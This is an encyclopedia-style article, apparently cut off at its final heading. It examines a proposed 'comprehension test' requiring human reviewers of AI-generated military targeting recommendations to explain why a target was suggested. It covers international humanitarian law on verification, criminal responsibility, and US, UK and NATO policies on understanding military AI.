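# The comprehension test for operators of AI targeting systems

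## The test and the systems it applies to

The comprehension test is a proposed standard for people who review targets that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has put forward for attack. Reviewers pass if they can explain why the system proposed a given target. Armed forces now use software that searches drone video, satellite pictures, phone records and other intelligence for people and objects they might attack, and they generally promise that a human will make the final decision. The test is meant to specify what that person must understand for the promise to mean much.

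Khyati Singh, a research analyst at the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) in New Delhi, proposed the comprehension test on 11 March 2026 in the Small Wars Journal commentary *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* The test is the question "Can the human operator explain why the AI is recommending a particular target?" The operator here is whoever reviews the recommendation and accepts it, rejects it or passes it on. Singh expects the operator to know the system's inputs (in her example, it is tracking movement), its logic (it flags a certain kind of object, such as a vehicle) and its shortcomings (it cannot tell a combatant carrying a weapon from a civilian carrying a shovel), but not to understand its code. This kind of knowledge is functional understanding. Singh concludes that an operator who lacks it, and so cannot explain why the system recommended a target,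 is "unable to legally or operationally validate that target".

Her examples are uneven. The shovel example is exact and identifies a legally important distinction that the machine cannot make. The logic example is much less informative, because an operator could repeat that the system flags vehicles like this one without knowing what about this vehicle caused the flag. The least settled part of the test is probably how much detail it requires on this point.

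Singh offers the comprehension test, along with a time test and a legal agency test, as benchmarks for "meaningful human control", a phrase that states and civil society groups use for the idea that a person should actually control the use of force and not just be present. Under the time test, the operator must have long enough to make a real legal assessment. Under the legal agency test, a person must make the final decision and remain free to reject any recommendation, even one with high statistical confidence.

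The test is one author's proposal, made in a short commentary. Singh reports no trial of it and gives no rule for deciding when an operator's answer is good enough. MP-IDSA's notice *Khyati Singh’s Article ‘Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?’* (2026) carries a disclaimer that the views are her own and not those of the institute or the Indian government. No armed force or official body appears to have adopted the test under that name.

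### What kind of software this is

The test applies to decision support systems, which are software that processes data and advises a person, who then decides. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish them from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on. A decision support system need not be connected to a weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by whether they are built to describe data, make predictions from it, or prescribe a course of action. Many systems do more than one of these.

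That overlap matters for the test because a single recommendation can pass through several different pieces of software. Three kinds of component come up often.

An image detector finds and labels objects in pictures or video. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, compared an early version to a James Bond chase through a marketplace, with labels popping up on the screen for a motorbike, a vehicle and a basket. In the US military's Maven Smart System, a potential target in live video appears inside a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The detector's output is a claim about what is in view, not about who owns a vehicle or what it is for.

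A scoring model gives each person or place a number. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a US National Security Agency program, Skynet, that reportedly used data about calls and movements from Pakistan's mobile phone network to look for couriers who carried messages for terrorist organisations. Suspected couriers got high scores and civilians got low ones. The scores were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets. Unlike a detector, which describes, a scoring model uses things an armed force can record, such as calls and routes, to predict something it cannot observe directly, such as membership of a terrorist organisation.

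The newest component is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which can summarise reports, answer questions in ordinary language and put a list in order. A US defence official described one possible use, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). Staff might give the model a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, taking into account factors such as where aircraft currently are. The model's ranking, which people would then vet, is prescription or close to it.

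Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one such system often does not apply to another, and their examples illustrate what Singh calls shortcomings. The concerns about a face recognition system are false matches and bias related to people's appearance. These mostly don't apply to a system that transcribes and translates intercepted speech, but that system may flag a harmless local expression as suspect because its developers trained it on too little of the dialect. Knowing where the face recognition system fails therefore doesn't tell an operator where the translation system fails, and the operator needs to know the shortcomings of both if a recommendation depends on both.

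### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional account of an attack, based on technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. An army is watching a town across the border from which the opposing army has launched attacks. Its software scans satellite pictures for changes and in one month flags twelve sites. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. At this point the analyst can only guess whether the trucks have anything to do with the war.

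The army then draws an electronic boundary around the centre and logs every phone that crosses it, dozens a day. One of these phones sends a text message. The analyst has the original and a machine translation containing the words "launching soon", but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Telecoms records tie the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring model has already rated the town's residents from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. The system counts anyone rated 7 or above as a member, and Christo is rated 7.

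The analyst can open the evidence behind the number, which includes some social media posts (also machine-translated), six phone calls to members of the opposing army in two weeks, and three journeys near one of its bases. It also includes the share of Christo's online contacts who belong to that army, about 20 percent on Instagram and 30 percent on Facebook. But the phrase "launching soon" has triggered an emergency protocol, which leaves three minutes for the review. The analyst looks at part of the file and confirms the rating. Airwars points here to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Unit command receives a system-generated report and quickly approves the next step, a surveillance drone. If the translation was wrong, an official report now presents the mistake as an imminent threat, and nobody at command has seen the original message.

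Emergencies are the hard case. Suppose instead that nobody declares an emergency and the staff propose the community centre itself as a target through the usual process.

Nomination comes first. Under *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual of joint targeting, staff start an electronic folder for anything someone has identified as a potential target, and they use it to hold the intelligence, planning and legal information about that target. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder is meant to show the evidence that a building is, say, an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store full of civilian customers. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, a basic entry must cover identification, location, function, significance and description. For the community centre, the satellite software can supply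 the location, but a person has inferred the function from trucks, phones and one text message.

Next, intelligence staff check whether the intelligence behind the entry is accurate, a step NATO calls quality control. They look at reports and sources, whereas the analyst looked at a map and a score. A US commander can also ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target, or give their own view of it, if there is a high risk that the staff have mischaracterised it or that it also has a civilian use. A former community centre seems a reasonable candidate for vetting. Vetting is optional, and under *JP 3-60* the agencies' answer does not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

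The next step is validation. In NATO, this is done by a board chaired by the commander or a delegate and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether attacking it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources behind it are accurate and credible. (Validation here is a staff procedure, distinct from verification, which is an attacker's legal duty to do everything feasible to check that the law permits an attack on the target.) NATO also expects the people who develop targets to consult legal advisers before this stage. The information available to the board and its legal adviser depends on what earlier staff put in the target folder, and the flag that started the process may have been reduced to a sentence or left out.

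Specialists then match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander approves a prioritised list. In NATO, that list amounts to a formal order to engage. The commander sees the community centre as one entry among others, with a briefing on it if the staff think one is needed.

The software also shows these people different information. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists fitting information to each user's role among the defining functions of such systems. An officer who directs artillery for an army corps might get a list of likely threats, an order of priority and a suggestion of which units could best engage them. In public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS describes them, a user picks a detected target and compares aircraft or other means of striking it by time, distance and fuel. That user sees a recommendation about how to strike,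 while the earlier recommendation that there was something to strike went to someone else.

It is unclear who is supposed to take the test. Singh writes of "the human operator", and also of commanders and military lawyers who have to justify a selection. But in the chain above, the board that validates the target may never have seen the score, and the analyst who could say something about the score has no part in validation. Nadibaidze and colleagues note more generally that several people and systems usually share one decision. One sensible reading is that somebody close to the system must be able to give the explanation, which must then be passed on with the target to whoever relies on it.

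Shrinking staffs make this more pressing. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. On those figures, each person is responsible for work that about a hundred people used to share.

### Cause, trust and lawfulness

If Christo's name reached the validation board as well, a member might ask the analyst why the system picked him. The analyst could give at least three quite different answers, each a fair reply.

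One answer explains what caused the score. The analyst might say that Christo scored seven because of the six phone calls, and would have scored six without them. If that is what happened inside the model, the explanation is faithful, not merely plausible. But it doesn't show whether the score should be believed at all, because a man who repairs phones and has soldiers among his customers might make the same six calls.

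Another answer gives grounds for trusting the score. Suppose the army has checked several hundred earlier sevens from this region against other evidence, and most turned out to be members of the opposing army. That is a good reason to take the score seriously, and the analyst can give it without knowing which piece of evidence was decisive in Christo's case. Without some check of this sort, the score is hard to interpret. Neither a seven out of ten nor the confidence score that a detector attaches to its yellow box can be read as a probability until someone has compared such scores with how often the system was right, so a seven need not mean a 70 percent chance. Even a good record covers people in general, and may be of little help in judging a phone repairer.

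Neither answer establishes that an attack would be lawful. NATO doctrine states that calling something a target does not mean forces may lawfully engage it, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement. The community centre shows this more clearly than Christo does. NATO's term "positive identification" means reasonable certainty that something is a valid military objective, and it has two parts, location and function. Even if the detector is right about the trucks and the crates, and everyone on the board knows how it works and how well it has performed, the crates may still hold food. If they hold weapons, the staff must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

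Conversely, suppose the software flagged the centre for a poor reason, such as a new roof that changed how the building looked from above, and a patrol then photographed rockets stacked in the main hall. The centre may now be a lawful target, and the board's members can explain why without learning what triggered the flag.

This case complicates Singh's claim that an operator without the "why" cannot validate a target. If "why" means the cause of the output, the claim is too strong, because the board can validate the centre on the evidence of the rockets. If it means grounds for trusting the output, the claim looks right, at least when the operator has no other evidence and so no other basis for validating the target. Singh does not separate these meanings, and her three requirements cover both. Knowing the system's inputs and logic roughly explains the cause of an output, while knowing its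 shortcomings mostly gives the operator reasons not to trust it. None of the three is enough to determine whether the attack would be lawful, but the shovel example shows how they can help. An operator who knows that the system cannot tell a weapon from a shovel also knows that they need another source to establish whether the man on the screen has a weapon.

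## What the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to know

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no rule about explaining a computer's recommendations. If Singh is right that an operator who doesn't know why a target was recommended cannot legally validate it, that requirement must follow from older, more general duties on attackers. She cites the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality, but no treaty article. Most of the relevant articles are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

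### The treaty rules

Under Article 52(2), attackers may strike an object only if it is a military objective. This means the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, but a disused community centre would need a more specific military connection, such as rockets in the main hall. Both conditions depend on the building and the state of the war, not on whether the software flagged it. Under the separate rules for people, an attacker may target members of the opposing armed forces, with exceptions such as medics and the wounded, and may target civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Christo's friendships with soldiers would not make him a lawful target.

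Under the duty of verification in Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking it. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how the negotiators considered a stricter duty to "ensure" that targets are military and rejected it as unrealistic. An attacker who makes every feasible check and still gets it wrong has therefore not broken this rule. The paper is about weapons that choose their own targets, but its account of the duty covers attacks in general.

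The British military manual, which Sari cites, applies the duty to anyone who has any discretion over how an attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. An analyst who passes on a rating but has no say over any attack may not owe the duty. The people who do owe it may be the ones furthest from the software, so it is more important that they learn what the analyst knows about a rating.

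If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, and it would cover the community centre.

Finally, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. As Sari points out, nobody can assess either the harm or the advantage without knowing the target's nature, function, location and surroundings. A bare output such as "military site, 0.93" helps very little, because the staff can't tell from it whether the hall contains a dozen rifles or most of the region's rockets. They therefore can't judge what destroying the hall would achieve, or whether an explosion inside would bring down the houses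 next door. They need a fuller description of the target, and learning what triggered the flag would provide one only if the trigger was the contents of the hall.

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are among the states not party to the Protocol. Customary law, including the duty to verify, still binds them, but states have disagreed about how much of the Protocol's rule on doubt is also customary. In an earlier edition of its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense resisted a presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the department's concern that such a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law.

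The Department of Defense changed its position in July 2023. Under its current manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders start from that presumption and make a judgment in good faith. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, described the presumption as a legal duty and added that commanders may still make timely decisions in high-intensity conflicts. The same revision added a list of feasible precautions for verifying targets. The first is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind the assessment, and an unexplained output needs such a review.

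### What a reasonable commander may believe

Courts judge an attacker on the information available at the time. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeals judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was being used to make an effective contribution to military action. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them from all sources.

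So a sincere belief is not enough. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal would not accept an unsupported assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. As Sari recounts, they looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. A commander whose only justification is that the system flagged the building might face a similar difficulty, unless there was reason at the time to consider the flag credible.

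There is no agreed standard for how sure an attacker must be, and Sari collects several competing ones. At the strict end, the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight, a standard many lawyers reject as unworkable in war. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain want "reasonable certainty", while Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and rules out attacks based on speculation alone. Sari thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misconceived, because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake.

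None of these standards excludes a type of evidence. Commanders have long acted on reports from informants whose own sources they could not identify. They could still ask whether the informant had been right before, had access to the place in question, and had a reason to lie. An unexplained output seems to be the same kind of information, and the weight it deserves depends on what the staff know about its reliability. They can assess that from an explanation of the output or from the system's record in similar conditions, though it is disputed whether a good record can substitute for an explanation.

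Under the British wording, if the evidence behind a score is one click away, as Christo's phone calls and journeys were, it is information reasonably available to the analyst. An attacker who could have looked at it and didn't may have failed to do everything feasible. Oddly, a system that cannot give reasons leaves its user with less to check at the time, and it shifts the legal pressure back to whoever bought the system.

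### Where the "why" fits into verification

Sari divides verification into four elements, which makes it easier to see what an explanation could contribute. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the target meets the legal definition, and confirms that the target about to be hit is the one the staff assessed. He calls this last step individuation.

For the community centre, gathering information means obtaining the satellite pictures and perhaps sending a patrol. The reason the software flagged the building matters mostly for judging reliability, since a flag caused by a new roof is very weak evidence. The legal decision depends on what is in the building, and individuation depends on whether the pilot is looking at the right one. The duty also continues until the attack begins. Sari cites the British manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops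 being a military objective once the unit moves out. An operator could therefore fully explain why the software flagged a building on Monday without having verified what the building is being used for on Friday.

Sari also argues that the treaty reserves none of the four elements for humans. A machine could in principle perform all of them, provided that it can verify targets to the necessary standard and that the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But if people can feasibly do part of the checking, and do it with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part. This qualification is likely to matter more for decision support systems than for autonomous weapons, because a person always receives a decision support system's output.

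The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that this "cannot be delegated to machine processes", though machines may do technical work. The legal scholar Damian Copeland, whom Sari also cites, argues that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" in the treaty clearly imply human thought. Both are discussing autonomous weapons, but the argument also applies to decision support. If the law relies on a person who can doubt, that person needs information that could give grounds for doubt. An operator who has only a label can accept or reject it but has no grounds for doing either, so it is hard to say that a human determined anything. In effect, opacity has removed the human judgment that the law presupposes, even though a human pressed the button. This is probably the best legal argument for Singh's claim.

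Sari replies that the rule on doubt prescribes what must happen when information falls short, but doesn't specify who or what must apply it. Software that holds back whenever its confidence is below a set level gives effect to the presumption. That seems right as a reading of the text, but it depends on someone having checked the system's confidence scores against its results, since software that gives wrong answers high scores will not hold back. The test in Karadžić also concerns what the attacker could reasonably have believed, so somebody must have had grounds for belief. Those grounds might be a photograph or a record of past accuracy, and need not include what caused the output.

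Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, start from foresight. The rules on attacks use phrases like "may be expected" and "anticipated", and a commander who cannot predict how a system will behave cannot form the expectations these rules require. In their summary, Kwik and van Engers conclude that using fully opaque AI "could violate" the law, but in their final sentence they call it "clear" that sacrificing all interpretability would not conform. The more cautious claim is better supported, because they accept that no rule expressly prohibits opaque AI, and most of their argument shows that opacity makes legal duties harder to fulfil.

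They ask only that the commander have a reasonable understanding of how the system will work in the situation at hand, including how crowds or enemy countermeasures might interfere with it. They think it unrealistic to expect anyone in the field to trace an algorithm, and they would not press for interpretation of the system at that stage. The understanding they ask for is close to Singh's functional understanding, but it is knowledge of how a system behaves in general, and an operator could have it without being able to explain any single recommendation.

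Kwik and van Engers mainly have physical weapons in mind and set aside purely digital tools that support tactical decisions. The user of a weapon has to foresee what it will do after launch. Decision support software does nothing to the target by itself, so its user has to foresee when its advice is likely to be wrong.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raises ten questions about unexplained AI in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) and leaves several open. He asks whether a process can count as discriminating between civilian and military targets if nobody can explain its results, and whether good test results are enough when the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons. He also asks about systems of linked AI components, where someone might be able to explain each part but not the combined result. A targeting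 chain that runs from an image detector through a scoring model to a language model could easily have this problem. He responds to the objection that people make mistakes too by saying that others can usually find out what a person got wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with an AI process.

His eighth question, the closest to Singh's claim, is whether a human decision that relies on an unexplained output is "tainted". He answers that the state is responsible for deciding whether the systems it acquires are acceptable, and that a commander is entitled to assume an issued system complies with the law. The commander may therefore lawfully decide to use it within the limits the state has set.

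The assumption relieves a commander only of having to investigate whether the software is sound in general. The commander must still verify the particular target, just as a soldier who may assume that an army-issue rifle is a lawful weapon must still find out who is in the sights. Boothby and Singh could both be right, since he is mainly discussing permission to use the system and she is discussing permission to act on its recommendations.

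### A confirmed flag and a lone flag

If the patrol's photographs of rockets confirm the software's unexplained flag on the community centre, the staff can justify the target without knowing what the software detected. Without the photographs, the flag is the only evidence they have.

Confirming evidence must be truly independent. Sari reports that the Danish military manual calls for multiple and preferably independent types of information, and simple arithmetic shows how much that independence matters.

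Suppose 10 of a town's 1,000 buildings hold weapons, and the software flags 90 percent of the weapon stores and 5 percent of the other buildings. It will flag 9 stores and about 50 harmless buildings, so only about 15 percent of the flagged buildings will be weapon stores. If a second source has the same error rates but makes mistakes independently of the software, about 77 percent of the buildings flagged by both will be weapon stores. That would satisfy Norway's standard, and lawyers could argue about whether it amounts to reasonable certainty. If the second source repeats the software's mistakes because it relies on the same satellite pictures, the figure stays at about 15 percent.

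To tell these situations apart, the staff have to know what information the system used. Christo's analyst cannot treat his six calls to soldiers as confirming the rating of seven if the system used those calls to produce it, because that would count the same evidence twice. Singh's requirement that the operator know the inputs is therefore useful even when other evidence is available.

The entries below show what each reading of the law implies for the two cases, assuming the attack would be proportionate. None of these writers discusses the cases, so the entries apply their arguments to them.

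| Reading | Flag confirmed by independent evidence | The same flag alone |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Lawful if the rockets count as the "why"; otherwise the operator cannot validate the target | Unlawful |
| A person must know the grounds (built on the ICRC's premise) | Lawful, because people can judge the photographs | Unlawful, because no person has determined what the building is |
| Kwik and van Engers | Lawful | Probably unlawful if the system is fully opaque; arguable if the user can foresee its errors |
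| Sari | Lawful | Lawful only if the system is reliable enough and no better check is feasible |
| Boothby | Lawful | The commander may use the system within its limits, but the duty to verify the target remains |

The disagreement is thus almost entirely about the lone flag, and it shrinks when the staff have time. If they can send a drone or ask another intelligence agency, a further check is feasible and the treaty requires it on any reading. The readings still differ in urgent cases, such as the three minutes that followed the words "launching soon". Sari's reading could allow an attack then, if the system had an excellent record in similar conditions and waiting would mean that rockets landed on a city. It shouldn't on the figures above, because a flag that is wrong 85 times in 100 is a poor basis for believing that a building is a military objective, however little time there is.

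The law thus seems to support only the narrower version of Singh's claim, that an operator with no other evidence needs grounds for trusting the output. The difficult cases are those in which the only evidence is the output of a system with a strong record. Lawyers disagree about whether the law then requires a human who understands the grounds or just a sufficiently reliable process.

### What a weapon review can settle in advance

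Some of this work can happen before anyone proposes a target. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Kwik and van Engers note that lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol must formally review new weapons, but an inherently indiscriminate weapon is unlawful for those states too.

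A reviewer can determine whether the system can tell military from civilian targets at all. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan, a rocket used against Zagreb, as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in the city. For an AI system, the reviewer needs to know how often it errs and in what surroundings. Opacity makes this harder to establish, since data from the battlefield may differ from anything in the tests. The reviewer can also approve a system with conditions. A state might accept the software that flagged the community centre but forbid its use on buildings under snow, or require independent evidence before anyone acts on a flag against a civilian building.

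Boothby expects reviewers to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. The level required would depend on the system's purpose and the consequences of failure, and he suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten out of ten. Testers would have to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks that the system will handle in operations, and check that it reliably warns the operator whenever it is not working as designed. The review covers only the intended circumstances of use, so an army that starts using the system for something else needs new legal advice.

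It is less certain that decision support software gets such a review. Sari treats autonomous weapons as weapons in the legal sense partly because they apply force themselves, whereas decision support informs people who apply it. A government could conclude that software that only gives advice is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. Boothby assumes that reviews will cover it. His argument depends on this, because a commander's entitlement to trust an issued system has little basis if nobody has examined the system.

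Even a thorough review leaves much to the operator. No reviewer can know whether a particular building holds rockets, how old the current pictures are, or who lives next door. Someone on the spot must also notice when conditions have moved outside the approved limits, so they must know what those limits are. Kwik and van Engers give the example of a Patriot air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A major cause was insufficient effort during design to find the system's weaknesses, so its operators did not know to guard against them.

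In practice, an operator's knowledge of a system's shortcomings depends heavily on what the institution finds out and passes on. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI-derived recommendations that they "cannot fully audit". It would be unreasonable to expect that commander to discover the system's flaws, but more reasonable to expect them to learn a short list of known flaws beforehand and check whether any applies.

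### Ignorance and criminal responsibility

An attack can break the law of armed conflict without anyone committing a crime. The state is responsible for the breach, but a court can generally convict an individual only if that person had the necessary state of mind. Singh imagines a system that mistakes a hospital for a command centre and asks who is responsible: the commander who accepted a recommendation of nearly 100 percent in an emergency, the analyst who could not see the underlying data, or the programmer who wrote the algorithm months or years before. A court may well be unable to convict any of them.

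Kwik and van Engers explain why it can be hard to hold an operator criminally liable for a failure they did not know was possible. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person must generally intend a consequence or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An operator who had no idea that the system confuses hospitals with command centres lacks that knowledge. Some legal systems accept less, such as awareness of a risk that the person then accepts, but a user who knows nothing of the risk does not meet even that standard. To decide causation, courts often ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the result, and they may hesitate to blame a user when nobody can establish what made the system fail.

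Kwik and van Engers illustrate the problem with an American financial case. Michael Coscia was convicted over a trading program that placed false orders to manipulate the market, and the court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for this function. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned by itself that false orders were profitable, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Opacity can thus protect the people who use a system, which Kwik and van Engers regard as undesirable.

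By the same reasoning, passing the comprehension test increases an operator's exposure to prosecution. An operator who knows that the system cannot tell a rifle from a shovel, and who approves a strike on a man holding a long object without looking for other evidence, has knowingly risked killing a farmer. A colleague who had never heard of the problem would have a better defence for the same decision. An operator who thinks only about legal risk might therefore prefer not to learn what the system gets wrong.

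The duty to verify, however, applies whether or not the operator has studied the system, so ignorance that someone could feasibly have corrected does not excuse the breach itself. States must also act against violations that fall short of serious crimes, for instance through investigations, disciplinary action and new instructions. An army could discipline an operator who skipped the training on a system's limits, even if no prosecutor could prove intent. It could also investigate a more senior official who knew that the software mistook shovels for rifles and issued it without telling anyone.

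## What military policies and international texts ask operators to understand

The law of armed conflict sets a minimum, and an armed force can require more of its own staff. A military policy could settle the dispute over the lone flag by forbidding anyone to act on a recommendation that nobody can explain. The published policies mostly don't go that far. How close they come depends on who must understand a system, what they must know, how the force ensures that they know it, and whether the policy covers decision support software at all.

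### The American directive on weapons

The most detailed of these texts is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Its central rule is that both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

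Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Scharre (2023), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that this wording was new in 2023 and connects it with the rise of deep learning, whose neural networks are often hard to explain. The rule applies to the technology and its data, not to individual outputs. If an engineer could describe how developers trained a detector and which pictures they used, the department could plausibly claim to have complied, even if nobody knew why the detector had flagged a particular truck.

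A separate rule requires the screen and controls to be "readily understandable to trained operators". Its stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, but the details are about running the machine: which actions the operator and the system each perform, what state the system is in, and how to switch functions on and off. An operator could know all this without knowing why a target had appeared.

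The directive's closest match to Singh's test is a rule on training. The armed services must ensure that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including the effects of anything an adversary might do. They must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. "Functioning" is roughly what Singh calls logic, and "limitations" are what she calls shortcomings. Under the directive, a unit whose detector confuses rifles with shovels should learn about this error and that the enemy might exploit it. But a soldier can satisfy the rule at the end of a training course, before the system has recommended anything.

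It is less clear that the directive applies to the software Singh has in mind. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for prioritizing selected targets. A detector built into an armed drone is therefore covered, while the same detector running on a server at headquarters and feeding a map may not be. The directive relies on the department's dictionary to define "weapon system", and that definition includes a weapon's related equipment, so one could argue that the server is covered too.

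The directive also defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The analyst who confirmed Christo's rating operated neither, so on a narrow reading the training rule would cover the drone crew but not the analyst.

The department's compliance checks have another gap, because semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review that it requires before fielding most autonomous weapons. In that review, three senior officials must verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the system's limitations, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the incoming data and the way forces use the system. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons must still follow the general rules on testing and training, but they are presumably exempt from the review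 because a person picks the target, which makes the weapon seem less risky. That is reasonable if the person can judge what the system proposes, but the comprehension test exists because they may not be able to.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap in coverage by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. People who review its output would then probably count as operators, and the training rule would cover them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also complains that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", but wants to update the existing definitions. Neither change alone would require anyone to explain a particular target.

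### Principles for military AI in general

The broad principles that several governments have adopted for all their military AI cover decision support more clearly. The US was first, in February 2020, when the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, including that its AI should be "traceable". Developers and commanders must deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with data sources and design documents that others can audit. Since the principle applies to AI capabilities in general, it would cover an unarmed scoring model like the one that rated Christo.

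An earlier draft, the *DIB AI Principles supporting document* from the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology, limited the "appropriate understanding" to "technical experts". The department replaced that phrase with "relevant personnel", which could include an analyst, a legal adviser or a commander. The change helps Singh's case a little, because the final wording allows for the idea that users, and not only engineers, must understand the system. But it doesn't specify who is relevant or how much understanding is appropriate, so an official who wanted to do very little could still decide that it was enough for the engineers to understand the system.

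The British principle goes further. The Ministry of Defence published it in June 2022, and *Understanding for AI in UK Defence* reproduces it in full: "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". The word "outputs" covers targeting recommendations. The ministry adds that the knowledge needed will vary with the role and the system. It may include the system's general limitations, where it should not be used, how well it performs and how it might fail. This account of shortcomings is fuller than Singh's, which rests on a single example.

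If a "black box" can't be explained, the principle allows an audit of "either the systems or their outputs" instead, provided that the people who are formally responsible find it good enough. Those people may be senior officials who never see a target. In the terms used earlier, the ministry would accept grounds for trusting the system, such as a checked record of past ratings, instead of an explanation of what caused its output.

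*Understanding for AI in UK Defence* is a discussion aid for project teams, not policy, and was made in collaboration with Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory. It comes closer to Singh than the policy does. It suggests that explanations should clarify why a system "makes specific recommendations" and which data most influenced them. If that would give the operator too much information, it suggests that a short summary of the risks might do instead. It leaves open how much understanding is sufficient for a developer, an operator or a commander. Singh also leaves this open, so she would give little help to the people who are meant to apply the British principle on the point they find hardest.

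JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, sets out the ministry's binding rules for AI projects. Among other steps, project teams must carry out an ethical risk assessment, which the discussion aid does not replace. Teams therefore do most of the work while designing or buying a system. An assessment at that stage can establish whether operators will have the means to understand outputs, but not whether an analyst with three minutes left has understood a particular output.

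NATO included "explainability and traceability" among the principles in its 2021 AI strategy. Allies committed to making AI applications appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through review, verification and validation. The principle doesn't specify who should be able to understand the applications. It could mean a test engineer or a targeting board, and they would need very different information.

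The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it calls for training both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments in context and resist automation bias. A commander who approves the use of a scoring model in a region should therefore know its limits too. The declaration doesn't clearly cover the validation board, because the board approves targets and may not know that a model was involved.

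In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC recommended that AI tools support and improve human decision-makers' judgment without replacing it, and that people making life-and-death decisions have time to make them at a human pace. These recommendations are close to Singh's time test and legal agency test. They support the comprehension test indirectly, since a tool can hardly improve the judgment of someone who cannot assess its output.

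### The UN draft on autonomous weapons

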